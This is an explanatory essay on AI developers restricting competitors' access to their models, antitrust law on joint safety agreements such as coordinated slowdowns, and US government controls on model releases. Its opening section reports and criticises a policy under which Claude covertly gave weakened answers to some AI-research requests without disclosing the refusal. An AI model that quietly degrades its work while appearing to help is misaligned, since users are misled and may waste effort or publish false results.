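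That is about three requests in 10,000, but they could be a large share of a few customers' requests. If they all came from 0.1% of organisations, and those organisations sent an average amount of traffic, the limit would affect 30% of their requests. AI companies probably send much more traffic than average, so the real share was probably lower.

Critics objected within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Lambert calling the hidden loss of access "appalling" and anti-science. In his own article, Lambert accepted that Anthropic could openly redirect cyber and biology requests. He asked why it hadn't done the same for AI research and suspected it was protecting its market position.

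Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI who usually agrees more with Anthropic, wrote that its "secret sabotage" made people more likely to believe that AI companies use safety to justify monopoly. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the non-profit research group fast.ai, objected that Anthropic still used its best model for frontier research while undermining others who tried to do the same. Will Brown of Prime Intellect, an open-source AI start-up, pointed out that hidden limits could also hinder the outside firms that test models for safety, according to WIRED's *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*.

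The next day, Anthropic apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and said that, starting that week, Opus 4.8 would visibly answer the affected requests. Software that calls the model directly would receive a reason for each refusal.

Anthropic also explained why it had hidden the limit, in a statement that Willison reproduced in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (2026). It said that a visible safeguard takes time to build because it must withstand people probing it, while a hidden one can be narrower. Anthropic had wanted to release the model quickly with few mistaken refusals. It told WIRED that the visible version would have to catch more harmless requests.

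### What Anthropic corrected and what it kept

Anthropic's change addressed the critics' complaint about concealment but not their complaint about the restriction itself. Lambert's sharpest criticism was of the concealment. Howard objected to the restriction, and would have done so even if Anthropic had announced every refusal.

Concealing the limit was worse for users than openly refusing, even though it affected fewer of them. A researcher who sees a refusal can turn to another model, but one who unknowingly receives a weakened answer may waste weeks on it or publish a false result. Users the limit never affected would also have had reason to doubt any poor answer about machine learning.

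Anthropic's card lists undermining research at other AI developers among the ways a badly aligned Claude could cause harm. If Anthropic had deliberately weakened Claude's work for those developers, they would have found it harder to tell whether a bad answer came from Anthropic's rule or from a fault in the model.

Anthropic deserves some credit for disclosing the policy on the day of the release, which a company intent on secrecy wouldn't have done, and for reversing the hidden part within about a day. But the disclosure was a passage in a long document, and users couldn't tell from it whether the limit had affected a particular request.

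The restriction is still in place now that Anthropic has restored Fable 5 after a government-ordered suspension. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* lists it for both Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1. The article describes a "narrow set" of restricted tasks that includes writing kernels (small programs that run calculations on a chip) for certain non-standard chips.

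Of the later models, Opus 5 has no such limit, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, while Opus 5.5 has one similar to Fable's. When that limit applies, Opus 5 answers instead. A developer can therefore still get Anthropic's help with this work, but only from a weaker model.

Anthropic has given three reasons for the limit. The system card gives a safety reason, that other developers may lack adequate safeguards. In statements to the press, Anthropic added a national security reason, saying it wanted to stop foreign adversaries from using Claude to improve their chips and so erode an American advantage. But *Refusals and fallback*, Anthropic's guide for software developers, explains the category only by reference to the commercial terms, as help with "the development of competing AI models". A heading in the revised system card also calls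 the original measures "competitive use safeguards".

All three reasons could be sincere. But the guide gives developers who encounter the refusal only a commercial explanation, which makes it harder for Anthropic to present the limit as purely a safety measure.

### The limit under the five tests

Anthropic is concerned about developers with weak safeguards, but the classifier described in the system card detects a type of work, not weak safeguards. As published, the description implies that OpenAI and a careless start-up would get the same refusal, so the limit corresponds more closely to rivalry than to danger. Anthropic could reply that it can't inspect every customer's safety measures, but its Responsible Scaling Policy already makes some commitments depend on how well its strongest competitors control their models, so it expects to judge at least those few. The national-security reason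 better fits the part of the limit about unusual chips, but it doesn't explain why an American developer should be refused.

The limit also doesn't apply to Anthropic. The card describes Anthropic staff using Mythos 5 for their own work, including an investigation into ways of steering models. If the model speeds up AI research enough to be dangerous, Anthropic's use of it is dangerous too, and if it doesn't, limiting everyone else prevents little harm. Anthropic's best answer is that a moderate speed-up is acceptable at a developer with strong safeguards but not at one without them. This is coherent, but it depends on the quality of Anthropic's safeguards, which Anthropic mostly assesses itself.

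Howard proposed the opposite rule, in which the developer with the best model would agree not to use it for frontier research, while everyone else could. He argued that the frontier would then stand still by definition, but a competitor that caught up could go on to overtake the leader, and the leader could still make progress without its best model. There would also be more developers at the frontier, each with less room to slow down. His proposal would spread the commercial benefits more fairly, but it could easily speed up the race.

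A less restrictive rule than Anthropic's might protect nearly as well. The company already vets security firms and life-science organisations, and it could do the same for AI developers that show adequate safeguards or academic groups with too little computing power to train a frontier model. Vetting may fail against a well-funded foreign group that hides its identity. That risk is a good reason to keep the classifier for unvetted customers, but not to refuse vetting altogether.

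Anthropic has improved most on openness. Users now see when the limit applies, and Anthropic publishes examples of the work the limit covers. It doesn't publish the exact boundary, which is reasonable for safety reasons.

Anthropic's support pages direct customers with blocked cyber or biology work to verification programmes, but they list no such programme for AI development, so a competitor has no way to qualify. If the classifier is wrong, customers can only send feedback. When software calls the model directly, Anthropic also charges for refusals in this category that come before any output, but not for the equivalent cyber refusals. It says it does this because charging disrupts large-scale attempts to defeat its safeguards and because mistaken refusals are rare in this category.

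How much the limit hurts a competitor depends on which other models it can use. Anthropic's Dianne Penn told Goldman at the launch that Fable 5 performed 10 to 20 points better than Opus 4.8 or other frontier models, so the gap was substantial at first. OpenAI and Google can use their own models. Small developers and researchers who build open models have fewer alternatives, so the limit probably hurts them most.

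This also weakens the safety argument for the limit, because the limit does the least to slow the companies most able to build a dangerous model soon. The exception is a foreign developer with plenty of chips but weaker models, and Anthropic's national-security argument is strongest in that case.

The restriction looks more like an ordinary refusal to help competitors, with a plausible safety benefit, than like a safety rule that happens to inconvenience them. Anthropic's defenders can fairly say that such a refusal is legitimate, that it affects very little traffic, and that customers still get a capable model. These are reasons to let a company protect its business, but they don't show that the limit makes AI development safer.

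### When a developer withdraws its models from a competitor

Developers have also cut off whole companies from their models, mainly for commercial or contractual reasons. The first prominent case involved Windsurf, whose software helps programmers write code with models from several developers. In June 2025, amid reports that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf, Anthropic cut most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude with less than a week's notice. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, said it would be odd for the company to sell Claude to OpenAI. He also said that Anthropic was short of computing power and wanted to keep what it had for lasting customers.

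OpenAI's purchase of Windsurf fell through. Another AI company, Cognition, bought Windsurf in July, and Windsurf got Claude back. Anthropic's computing shortage is unlikely to have ended in those few weeks, so Anthropic probably cut off access mainly because OpenAI was the expected buyer.

In August 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude. It said that OpenAI's technical staff had used Claude's coding tools before GPT-5 launched, breaching its terms against building competing products. OpenAI replied that developers normally test each other's models to measure progress and improve safety. Anthropic said it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety evaluations. This was better than the hidden limit of 2026 because Anthropic openly refused a competing use and made an exception for safety work.

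A year later, OpenAI took a similar step against Cursor, another coding tool. SpaceX, which had merged with Elon Musk's AI company xAI in February 2026, agreed in June to buy Cursor's maker for $60 billion. Fortune (2026) reported that SpaceX wanted a coding product to compete with those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google, and that it was already training a model jointly with Cursor. The purchase closed on 14 August.

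Two weeks later, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it would end its contract with Cursor, and proposed 12 November 2026 as the shutoff date. OpenAI wrote that it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms of service. It alleged that Twitter, now part of SpaceX, had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought Twitter. Musk had also admitted under oath that xAI had distilled OpenAI's models, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition*. Shah and Kalia reported for Reuters that the change of owner gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel.

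OpenAI wrote that it uses custom contracts with large partners partly so that their products provide for "safety at scale". But its stated reason for leaving was that it didn't trust SpaceX to keep to a contract.

Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* reported that programmers could still connect their own OpenAI accounts to Cursor's chat and agent features, but not to others such as autocomplete. This fits that account, because OpenAI probably wouldn't have left that option open if it had thought Cursor's users were asking for something dangerous.

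Musk's admission and the model that SpaceX was training with Cursor gave the distrust some basis. OpenAI also stood to gain, because it sells its own coding product, Codex. The market research firm IDC argued in *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) that the decision strengthened Codex and turned access to models into a "competitive instrument". Cursor would also get none of OpenAI's future models under the existing agreement.

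Cursor's immediate loss was probably small. Its chief executive, Michael Truell, said OpenAI's models served about 5% of its user traffic, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*. He added that Cursor had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure".

Engadget reported that Anthropic kept supplying Cursor even though Cursor now belonged to a direct competitor. A year earlier, Anthropic had cut off most of Windsurf's access over a possible sale to a competitor, but the sale never took place.

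## Joint safety rules and antitrust law

OpenAI decided on its own to stop supplying Cursor, and US law leaves most companies free to choose their customers. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had agreed to cut Cursor off, Cursor would have lost several major suppliers at once, and a court would have treated the decision much more severely. Similarly, antitrust law gives a developer wide freedom to set safety rules for its own models, but courts examine rules more closely when competitors adopt them together, because joint rules can replace competition among the developers.

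### How a shared rule can shut out outsiders

A group that pools safety information gives its members an advantage over outsiders. Suppose six developers each find ten jailbreaks a month, with no overlap, and share them. Each member can then defend against sixty, while an outsider with equally good engineers can defend against only the ten it found. The advantage is fair to the extent that members earned it by contributing. It becomes exclusionary if the group turns away an outsider that offers to contribute and to keep the information secure.

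A group can also write terms that outsiders can't meet. For example, a standard might require developers to be able to withdraw a model from anyone who misuses it. A developer that runs its models on its own servers could comply, but a developer of open-weight models couldn't, however carefully it tested them. The standard would be reasonable for a model that could help start a pandemic but hard to defend for an ordinary coding assistant. *The “Safety” Cartel*, from the newsletter aicentral, argues more generally that a company that helps set a capability threshold gains some influence over when a competitor's model can clear it. An outsider can ignore a voluntary threshold until customers or legislatures require it, as many governments did with the electrical code.

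Finally, members may agree to limit their own output, for example by releasing models later or training smaller ones. Their customers then wait longer for better models. Outsiders may gain at first, since they can sell while members hold back. But that gives members a strong reason to want the limit extended to outsiders, by law or through conditions on access.

### The Frontier Model Forum and the White House accord

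The Frontier Model Forum has six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They don't include SpaceXAI or any start-up or smaller company, according to Just Security, a law and policy journal. The Forum has no say over releases or customers, so an outsider is more likely to be harmed by missing a warning that members share under their 2025 agreement than by breaking a Forum rule. If SpaceXAI never asked to join, the Forum hasn't excluded it, but its absence still matters for safety because it trains frontier models.

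Some members also own stakes in other members. Microsoft owns roughly 27% of OpenAI, and Amazon has a stake in Anthropic, as aicentral notes. A vote of six companies may therefore represent fewer than six independent interests.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026, has a different membership from the Forum. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) lists the companies that signed it with President Trump as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, now SpaceXAI. Amazon and Microsoft, both Forum members, were not among them. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) reports that the companies committed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and that Trump said he would name someone to oversee the accord. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is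 voluntary and no court can enforce it.

The president's signature doesn't exempt the companies from antitrust law. The accord probably carries little antitrust risk, because its controls, auditors and committees operate inside each company and don't require the signatories to limit output together. It could start to exclude competitors if government buyers required an approved auditor and only the largest developers could afford one.

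### What competitors may not agree

Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some of these agreements outright, or "per se", because they almost always harm customers. The main examples are agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output. Once a plaintiff proves such an agreement, the court doesn't consider whether it had good effects.

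Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement harms competition. The companies can reply that it also helps competition, for instance by making a new product possible, and the plaintiff can answer that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved the same benefit. Private plaintiffs who win can usually recover three times their losses, so even a small chance of losing in court can deter a company from joining an agreement.

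The leading case on safety as a defence is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics prevented members from discussing fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that price competition would push engineers into cheap, careless work and make buildings and bridges dangerous. The Supreme Court rejected this argument without deciding whether the danger was real. It held that courts applying the rule of reason consider only how an agreement affects competition, and that competitors can't defend an agreement by claiming that competition itself is harmful. Many products are dangerous if badly made, so a general exception for dangerous products would leave little of the Sherman Act, and a group that wants an exception has to ask Congress.

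Safety can still count as a benefit to competition when it makes a product better for its buyers. If a hospital can use a common test to see which model best resists manipulation, it can choose more wisely, and developers have to compete on safety. But preventing a pandemic mostly protects people who are not customers, and protecting them doesn't improve competition between AI companies. The economic case for coordination depends on the claim that competition makes developers move dangerously fast. That claim may well be true, but it closely resembles the engineers' argument.

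### Laws and official advice that reduce the risk

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which Congress first passed in 1984, reduces the antitrust risk for companies that do research together. Courts must judge a qualifying joint venture under the rule of reason. If the venture notifies the Justice Department and the FTC, a successful plaintiff can recover only its actual losses instead of three times as much. Developers that build a classifier together could use the act. But the act mostly excludes agreements about how members market their own products, so it would do little to protect developers that agreed to postpone a launch. *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, describes the act's protection as partial.

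In 2014, the Justice Department and the FTC issued a joint statement on sharing information about cyber threats. According to Mondaq, a site that publishes articles by law firms, the agencies considered properly designed exchanges unlikely to raise antitrust concerns if companies shared only technical information, such as the signs of an attack and ways to block it. They contrasted this with information about prices, costs, output, customers or strategic plans.

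Congress went further in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. According to ArcaMax, the act lets companies share cyber-threat information without incurring antitrust liability. It is due to expire on 11 December 2026. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that 35 business associations asked Congress in November to keep a provision in the House's annual defence bill that would extend the law through 2035. If the law expires, companies would still have the 2014 statement but would lose the statutory protection.

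There is less advice about other forms of cooperation. In December 2024, the agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which included explicit safety zones. They asked for comments on a replacement in February 2026 but had not issued one by the summer, according to aicentral. The International Center for Law & Economics suggested a safety zone for joint research by companies that together hold no more than 25% of a market. This might help a few small developers that share a laboratory, but it probably wouldn't cover the Forum's members.

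A company can also describe a plan to the Justice Department and request a business review letter stating whether the department currently intends to challenge it. The FTC issues similar advisory opinions. According to Just Security, an answer often takes months, which is too slow when developers need to respond to an attack. The department may also withdraw a letter later. It relaunched the letters on 8 July 2026 with an "open invitation" to companies, then on 5 August withdrew one it had given Institutional Shareholder Services in 1987 (Lent and Schwartz, 2026, *DOJ Revives Business Review Letters, Then Withdraws One*).

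People often use the words "exemption", "safe harbour" and "guidance" interchangeably, but the protection they offer differs a good deal.

| Instrument | Who creates it | Whom it binds | Does it stop private suits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exemption | Congress | Courts, agencies and private plaintiffs | It defeats them if the conduct qualifies |
| Safe harbour | Congress or an agency | Everyone if it is in a statute, otherwise only the agency, and loosely | Only if a statute says so |
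| Guidance | An agency | Nobody strictly; it says what the agency intends to challenge | No, though a court may find it persuasive |
| Advisory letter | An agency, at a company's request | Nobody strictly; it gives the agency's present view of the plan described | No |

Agency guidance doesn't stop a state attorney general from suing, and it can't create an exemption from antitrust law. Mondaq gives the example of a January 2025 FTC statement about workers who organise. The FTC could explain how it read the existing labour exemption, but it had no power to create a new one.

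### Three agreements, from low risk to high

Suppose four leading developers consider three forms of cooperation. In the first, one developer notices a criminal group using a recognisable series of prompts to make its model write malware, and sends the pattern to the others. In the second, all four adopt the same test of how well a model can attack computer networks. In the third, they agree not to release a stronger model for six months.

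| Agreement | What the developers stop deciding separately | Likely legal treatment | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange an attack signature | Almost nothing | Protected by the 2015 act if it counts as cyber-threat information; otherwise the rule of reason | Low |
| Adopt a common test | How to measure a danger | Rule of reason | Low to medium |
| Delay releases together | When to offer a better product | Possibly condemned outright | High |

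The attack signature helps each developer defend its own model and contains no information about prices or plans. A developer could still create an antitrust risk by adding a sentence that reveals its plans, such as "please fix this before our launch in March". The 2015 act might not cover a prompt that makes a model output instructions for growing a pathogen, since such a prompt may not count as a cyber threat. Sharing it would probably still be lawful under the rule of reason, because doing so improves each developer's product and doesn't reduce competition.

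The antitrust risk of the common test depends on what happens after a bad score. If each developer decides its own response, the test mainly gives customers better information. If all four promise not to release a model that fails, they have agreed to limit output under certain conditions, and the test starts to resemble a joint delay. The risk also depends on how they write the test. A panel made up only of the four could choose questions on which their own safeguards do well, and after *Allied Tube* a court would probably ask what had prevented that.

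The joint delay is the hardest to defend, because releasing better models sooner is one of the main ways developers compete. Holland & Knight warn that such an agreement can be characterised as an agreement to restrict output or slow innovation. A court might still apply the rule of reason because the case is unusual. The developers would then need to show a benefit to competition, and under *Professional Engineers* the argument that the world needed more time probably wouldn't qualify. Each developer could lawfully wait six months for its own reasons, provided that they hadn't agreed to do so.

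The same agreement would initially be just as vulnerable under European Union law. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, such as those that limit technical development or investment. But it allows agreements that contribute to technical or economic progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, restrict no more than necessary and don't eliminate competition. In 1999 the European Commission used this exception to accept an agreement among washing-machine makers to stop producing their least efficient models, partly because of the environmental benefit to society. Developers could therefore make their safety argument more directly under EU law than in a US court, but they would have to prove every condition, and a slowdown joined by all the leading developers would have trouble meeting the requirement not to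 eliminate competition. Even if Congress exempted the agreement from US antitrust law, EU law would still apply.

### The lawsuit over an alleged slowdown

On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in northern California. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the country. They claim that the companies agreed to slow down and that this reduced the value of the subscriptions (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

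The plaintiffs' main evidence is public. On 12 September Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay calling for the industry to slow down, and the leaders of the other three companies said the same day that they agreed with it. The plaintiffs also cite a July statement in which senior employees of several developers acknowledged competitive pressure not to slow down alone and asked governments to support a worldwide effort to slow automated AI development.

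The plaintiffs object to a private agreement among competitors. Their complaint argues that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous" (quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*). According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they don't object to a company that slows down by itself or to companies that ask the government for rules. Both are generally lawful. If the plaintiffs can prove an agreement, *Professional Engineers* gives them a strong argument.

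Proving an agreement will be difficult. Four executives who publicly like the same idea haven't necessarily promised each other anything, and companies may lawfully react to what their competitors say in public. OpenAI and SpaceXAI would also have been odd partners, because OpenAI had announced two weeks earlier that it couldn't trust SpaceX to keep to a contract. But OpenAI also said that it had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks, so at least three of the companies had private contact, and what they discussed would matter a great deal.

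The plaintiffs would also have to show that subscribers were harmed. Anthropic has since postponed training and OpenAI has held back GPT-6.1 Astra, but each company presented its delay as its own decision. No ruling on the claims appears to have been reported by the start of December. Even a weak case may make developers' lawyers more cautious about safety meetings, and agency guidance wouldn't have prevented the lawsuit.

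### The request for an exemption

Amodei had expected this problem and wrote in his essay that the government could help by issuing "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". But OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company didn't need a waiver for its talks with Anthropic and Google, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, likewise wrote that companies needn't wait for an exemption before starting the work, in a post quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*.

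Amodei and OpenAI may both be right, because discussing jailbreaks needs much less legal protection than agreeing on release dates. But the request seems to have grown. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reported on 7 October that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown.

In April, Omeed Assefi, then acting head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, said his team discussed AI companies' information-sharing "every single day". He was speaking after reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were working together against Chinese companies that copied their models, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026). He declined to comment on that case but said he was open to creative solutions.

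Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, was the most hostile to an exemption. Mondaq quotes him as saying, "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that the companies wanted lasting protection from competitors. His worry makes most sense if the companies get both regulation and an exemption. With only an exemption, the largest developers could slow down, but others would catch up. If they also won rules that smaller developers couldn't afford to follow, they could slow down without losing their lead. According to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*, some lawmakers and smaller technology companies raised similar doubts.

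Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under President Biden, argued that existing laws already cover dangerous or defective products and contain no exception for AI. This is a good response to anyone who wants looser rules for AI companies, but it doesn't really address Amodei's worry that a developer acting alone would fall behind.

Jonathan Kanter, who led the Antitrust Division in the same years, said that companies don't need to coordinate to sell safe products, and that real cooperation on safety needs no exemption because antitrust law doesn't prohibit it. He is probably right about sharing attack signatures and, in most cases, about common tests. His argument doesn't help developers who want to agree on a joint delay, and he seems to intend that, since he thinks a broad exemption could provide cover for a cartel.

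Stanley Woodward, the Justice Department official who now oversees the division, was the most open to discussion. He thought existing law could accommodate safety work, but he offered to meet any developer with a concern. Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA* reports that he said on 17 September that no developer had asked for a meeting, and that the government was considering whether to update the 2014 statement to cover AI threats. Koenig's report of an approach to regulators came almost three weeks later, so the two accounts don't necessarily conflict.

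The Justice Department does not appear to have issued the update by the start of December. An update could help by, for example, stating that prompts which defeat a classifier count as technical information. But it couldn't make a joint delay legally safe, because private plaintiffs could still sue and the courts would still follow *Professional Engineers*.

### What the Chamber of Commerce's experts said

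On 17 November the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, published *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a collection of antitrust experts' answers to a question about competitors that agree to slow or coordinate the release of new AI capabilities. The most common answer was that the companies need no exemption but that guidance would help. The Chamber chose the contributors, quotes them anonymously and does not say how many there were, so the collection is useful for its arguments but not as a measure of expert opinion.

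The contributors who opposed an exemption gave different reasons. One feared that Congress would write a rigid rule that would soon be out of date. Another pointed to industries' long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. A contributor who distrusted the developers' incentives preferred that government regulate AI before release, and another suggested a standard-setting body that would work within existing law. Several favoured business review letters, although one of them doubted that today's agencies would handle them well.

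One answer was that *Professional Engineers* arguably forbids weighing safety against competition under existing law, and that antitrust agencies lack the expertise to do it. Its author also argued that if agencies accepted safety as a reason to restrict competition, companies would soon ask them to accept other social goals too. The author still preferred guidance to an exemption, because an agency can correct guidance more easily. But if the law doesn't allow the weighing, guidance could do little for a joint delay, because an agency can promise not to sue but can't make the agreement lawful.

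### What the Banks–Schiff bill would allow

On 23 July, before Amodei's essay, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced a bill, and Representatives Bob Latta and George Whitesides led a matching one in the House. The sponsors mostly presented it as a defence against foreign theft. Senator Schiff's office (2026) quotes him as saying it would protect against distillation by letting American developers share more information.

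The text goes well beyond that. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would exempt two forms of conduct:

- Companies could exchange information or assistance about a covered risk, in good faith and for the exclusive purpose of dealing with it.
- They could agree to delay or otherwise limit the release, use, development, training or testing of AI, if their exclusive purpose was to reduce a covered risk and they first sent written notice to the head of the Antitrust Division.

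The covered risks include theft or distillation by certain foreign countries and their companies, help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapons, serious damage to critical infrastructure, and AI that escapes human control. They also include AI that improves itself in a way that makes one of these harms likely. Attack signatures and the results of a common test would usually qualify. The six-month delay would qualify too, so the exemption is much broader than the one for "safety conversations" that Amodei asked for. The developers would have to give notice of the delay but wouldn't need permission or have to wait for a reply.

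The bill's exemption is an affirmative defence, so a subscriber could still sue, and the developers would have to prove that they acted in good faith and with an exclusive purpose. The bill counts a purpose as exclusive if no more than an "insubstantial part" of the action serves any other purpose. Developers would often gain commercially from a delay, so this standard would be hard to meet. It also makes the case depend on motive, which is a poor guide to how much a rule harms a competitor.

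The bill's protection for competitors has a gap. The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026) from Senator Schiff's office states that price-fixing, market allocation, boycotts and monopolisation would stay illegal. However, the bill's clause on this applies only to exchanges of information and assistance, and no equivalent clause covers joint limits. The bill also doesn't explicitly restrict companies to limiting their own AI. Four developers might therefore argue that they could jointly refuse to supply a company whose safeguards they considered weak. They would still have to prove that safety was their only purpose, and a court might read the exemption more narrowly. Congress could remove the doubt by extending the clause to joint limits.

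An excluded competitor might not know about such an agreement, because the Justice Department would have to keep the notice from the public. The department could use the notice only to decide whether to seek a court order. Some secrecy is sensible, since a notice might describe a weakness that hasn't been fixed. But the bill would also keep secret the terms of the restriction, which an outsider would need to know to challenge it.

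An earlier draft, the U.S. House's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), gave the antitrust agencies more power. Latta offered it in June as an amendment to the House's defence bill. It differs from the later bill in three important ways.

| | June amendment | July bill |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives notice of a joint delay | The Attorney General and the FTC | The head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division |
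| Who may ask a court to stop the conduct | The Attorney General or the FTC | The Attorney General |
| When the government can overcome the exemption | It finds bad faith or unreasonable anticompetitive acts | The companies fail to prove their purpose, or the government shows that their conduct would probably increase the covered risks overall |

Under the June version, an agency could have stopped a sincere safety agreement because it harmed competition unreasonably. Under the July version, once the companies had proved their purpose, the government would have to show that the agreement made AI more dangerous. That may suit an emergency, when there is little time to argue about market shares. But it leaves competitors with much less protection if the companies choose, from several agreements that would reduce the danger equally well, the one that hurts outsiders most.

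The bill has support from both parties. The House version had five Republican and four Democratic co-sponsors, according to the American Institute of Physics tracker *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026). The Senate version went to the Judiciary Committee, but its supporters have also looked for a faster route. Ashley Gold's *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026), published by Semafor in September, reported that senators had tried to attach it to the annual defence bill. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety* cites a Bloomberg report, based on one unnamed person, that the defence bill already contained the measure.

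The exemption isn't law yet. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the Senate failed in July to begin debate on its defence bill, and at the start of December lawmakers were still negotiating what to add to the final version. If Congress doesn't pass the exemption before its term ends in early January, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress, which Democrats will control. Whitesides, who led the House version, would be well placed to do so because he now co-chairs a new cross-party group on AI safety.

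## Government control of access and mandatory rules

Antitrust law limits what competitors may agree among themselves, but it doesn't stop a government from delaying a release or imposing a safety rule on all of them. A government can control access to a particular model, as a developer does when it vets applicants, or it can set mandatory rules for every frontier developer. The US government began controlling access in June 2026, and by the end of November, Anthropic and OpenAI had published competing ideas about mandatory rules.

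### The June order

The Trump administration had opposed heavy regulation of AI, but it changed its position because of models that could find software flaws. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported in early May that the White House was weighing an executive order. Two months earlier, the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company raised ethical and safety concerns about using AI in war. Trump had also told federal agencies to stop using Claude, and Anthropic had sued.

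The White House abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft in late May, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026). The draft gave the government up to 90 days with a new model before its developer could share it with partners. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, according to the lobbying firm BGR in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). On 2 June, Trump signed a version with a 30-day period.

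The order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told agencies to set up a voluntary process within 60 days:

1. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests of cyber ability to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model".
2. The developer gives the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
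3. The developer and the government together select the partners that get early access.

The order doesn't authorise a mandatory licence for new models. Its 30-day period comes before the release to trusted partners, so the public may wait considerably longer.

Leading American developers are often only months apart. A 30-day review uses up a third of a three-month lead, and the 90 days in the draft would have used up all of it. If every leading developer goes through the same review, none loses its place. But the process is voluntary, so a developer that cooperates may lose time relative to one that doesn't.

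### The directive and the approved customers

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 a week after the order, before the government had finished designing the voluntary process. Within days, the administration issued a directive barring foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic then took both offline for everyone, the Associated Press reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026). Anthropic probably had no quick way to check every user's nationality. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, calls the directive an unprecedented use of export controls, the rules on sending sensitive technology abroad.

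Alex Stamos, a security expert at Stanford, said almost nobody in his industry believed the directive had a factual basis. He had reviewed an analysis of research on Fable 5 by Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud provider, and found no risks beyond those of other publicly available models, including Chinese ones. Stamos is an executive at an AI security company, and the government may have had classified evidence that he hadn't seen. But if he was right, the directive significantly harmed Anthropic's customers and gave the public little protection, because an attacker could have used another model.

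On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Fable 5 stayed offline, although Anthropic had presented it as the safer version. A small group of known defenders may well present less risk than the general public, even with a more dangerous model. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote to Anthropic that it had made significant progress on the government's concerns.

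OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol the same day and, at the administration's request, released it only to about 20 customers that the administration had approved. OpenAI did not name them. It said Sol did not cross the company's risk threshold, though it acknowledged that there could be unforeseen risks. OpenAI accepted the arrangement as a temporary step but said government access control shouldn't become "the long-term default".

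O'Brien describes OpenAI's restriction as a response to a request and Anthropic's as compliance with a directive. The Center for American Progress argues that this difference means little, because OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic. No document shows that this was why OpenAI agreed, but a developer that can lose its main product within days of launch has a strong reason to grant a request.

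### Gold Eagle and the unpublished framework

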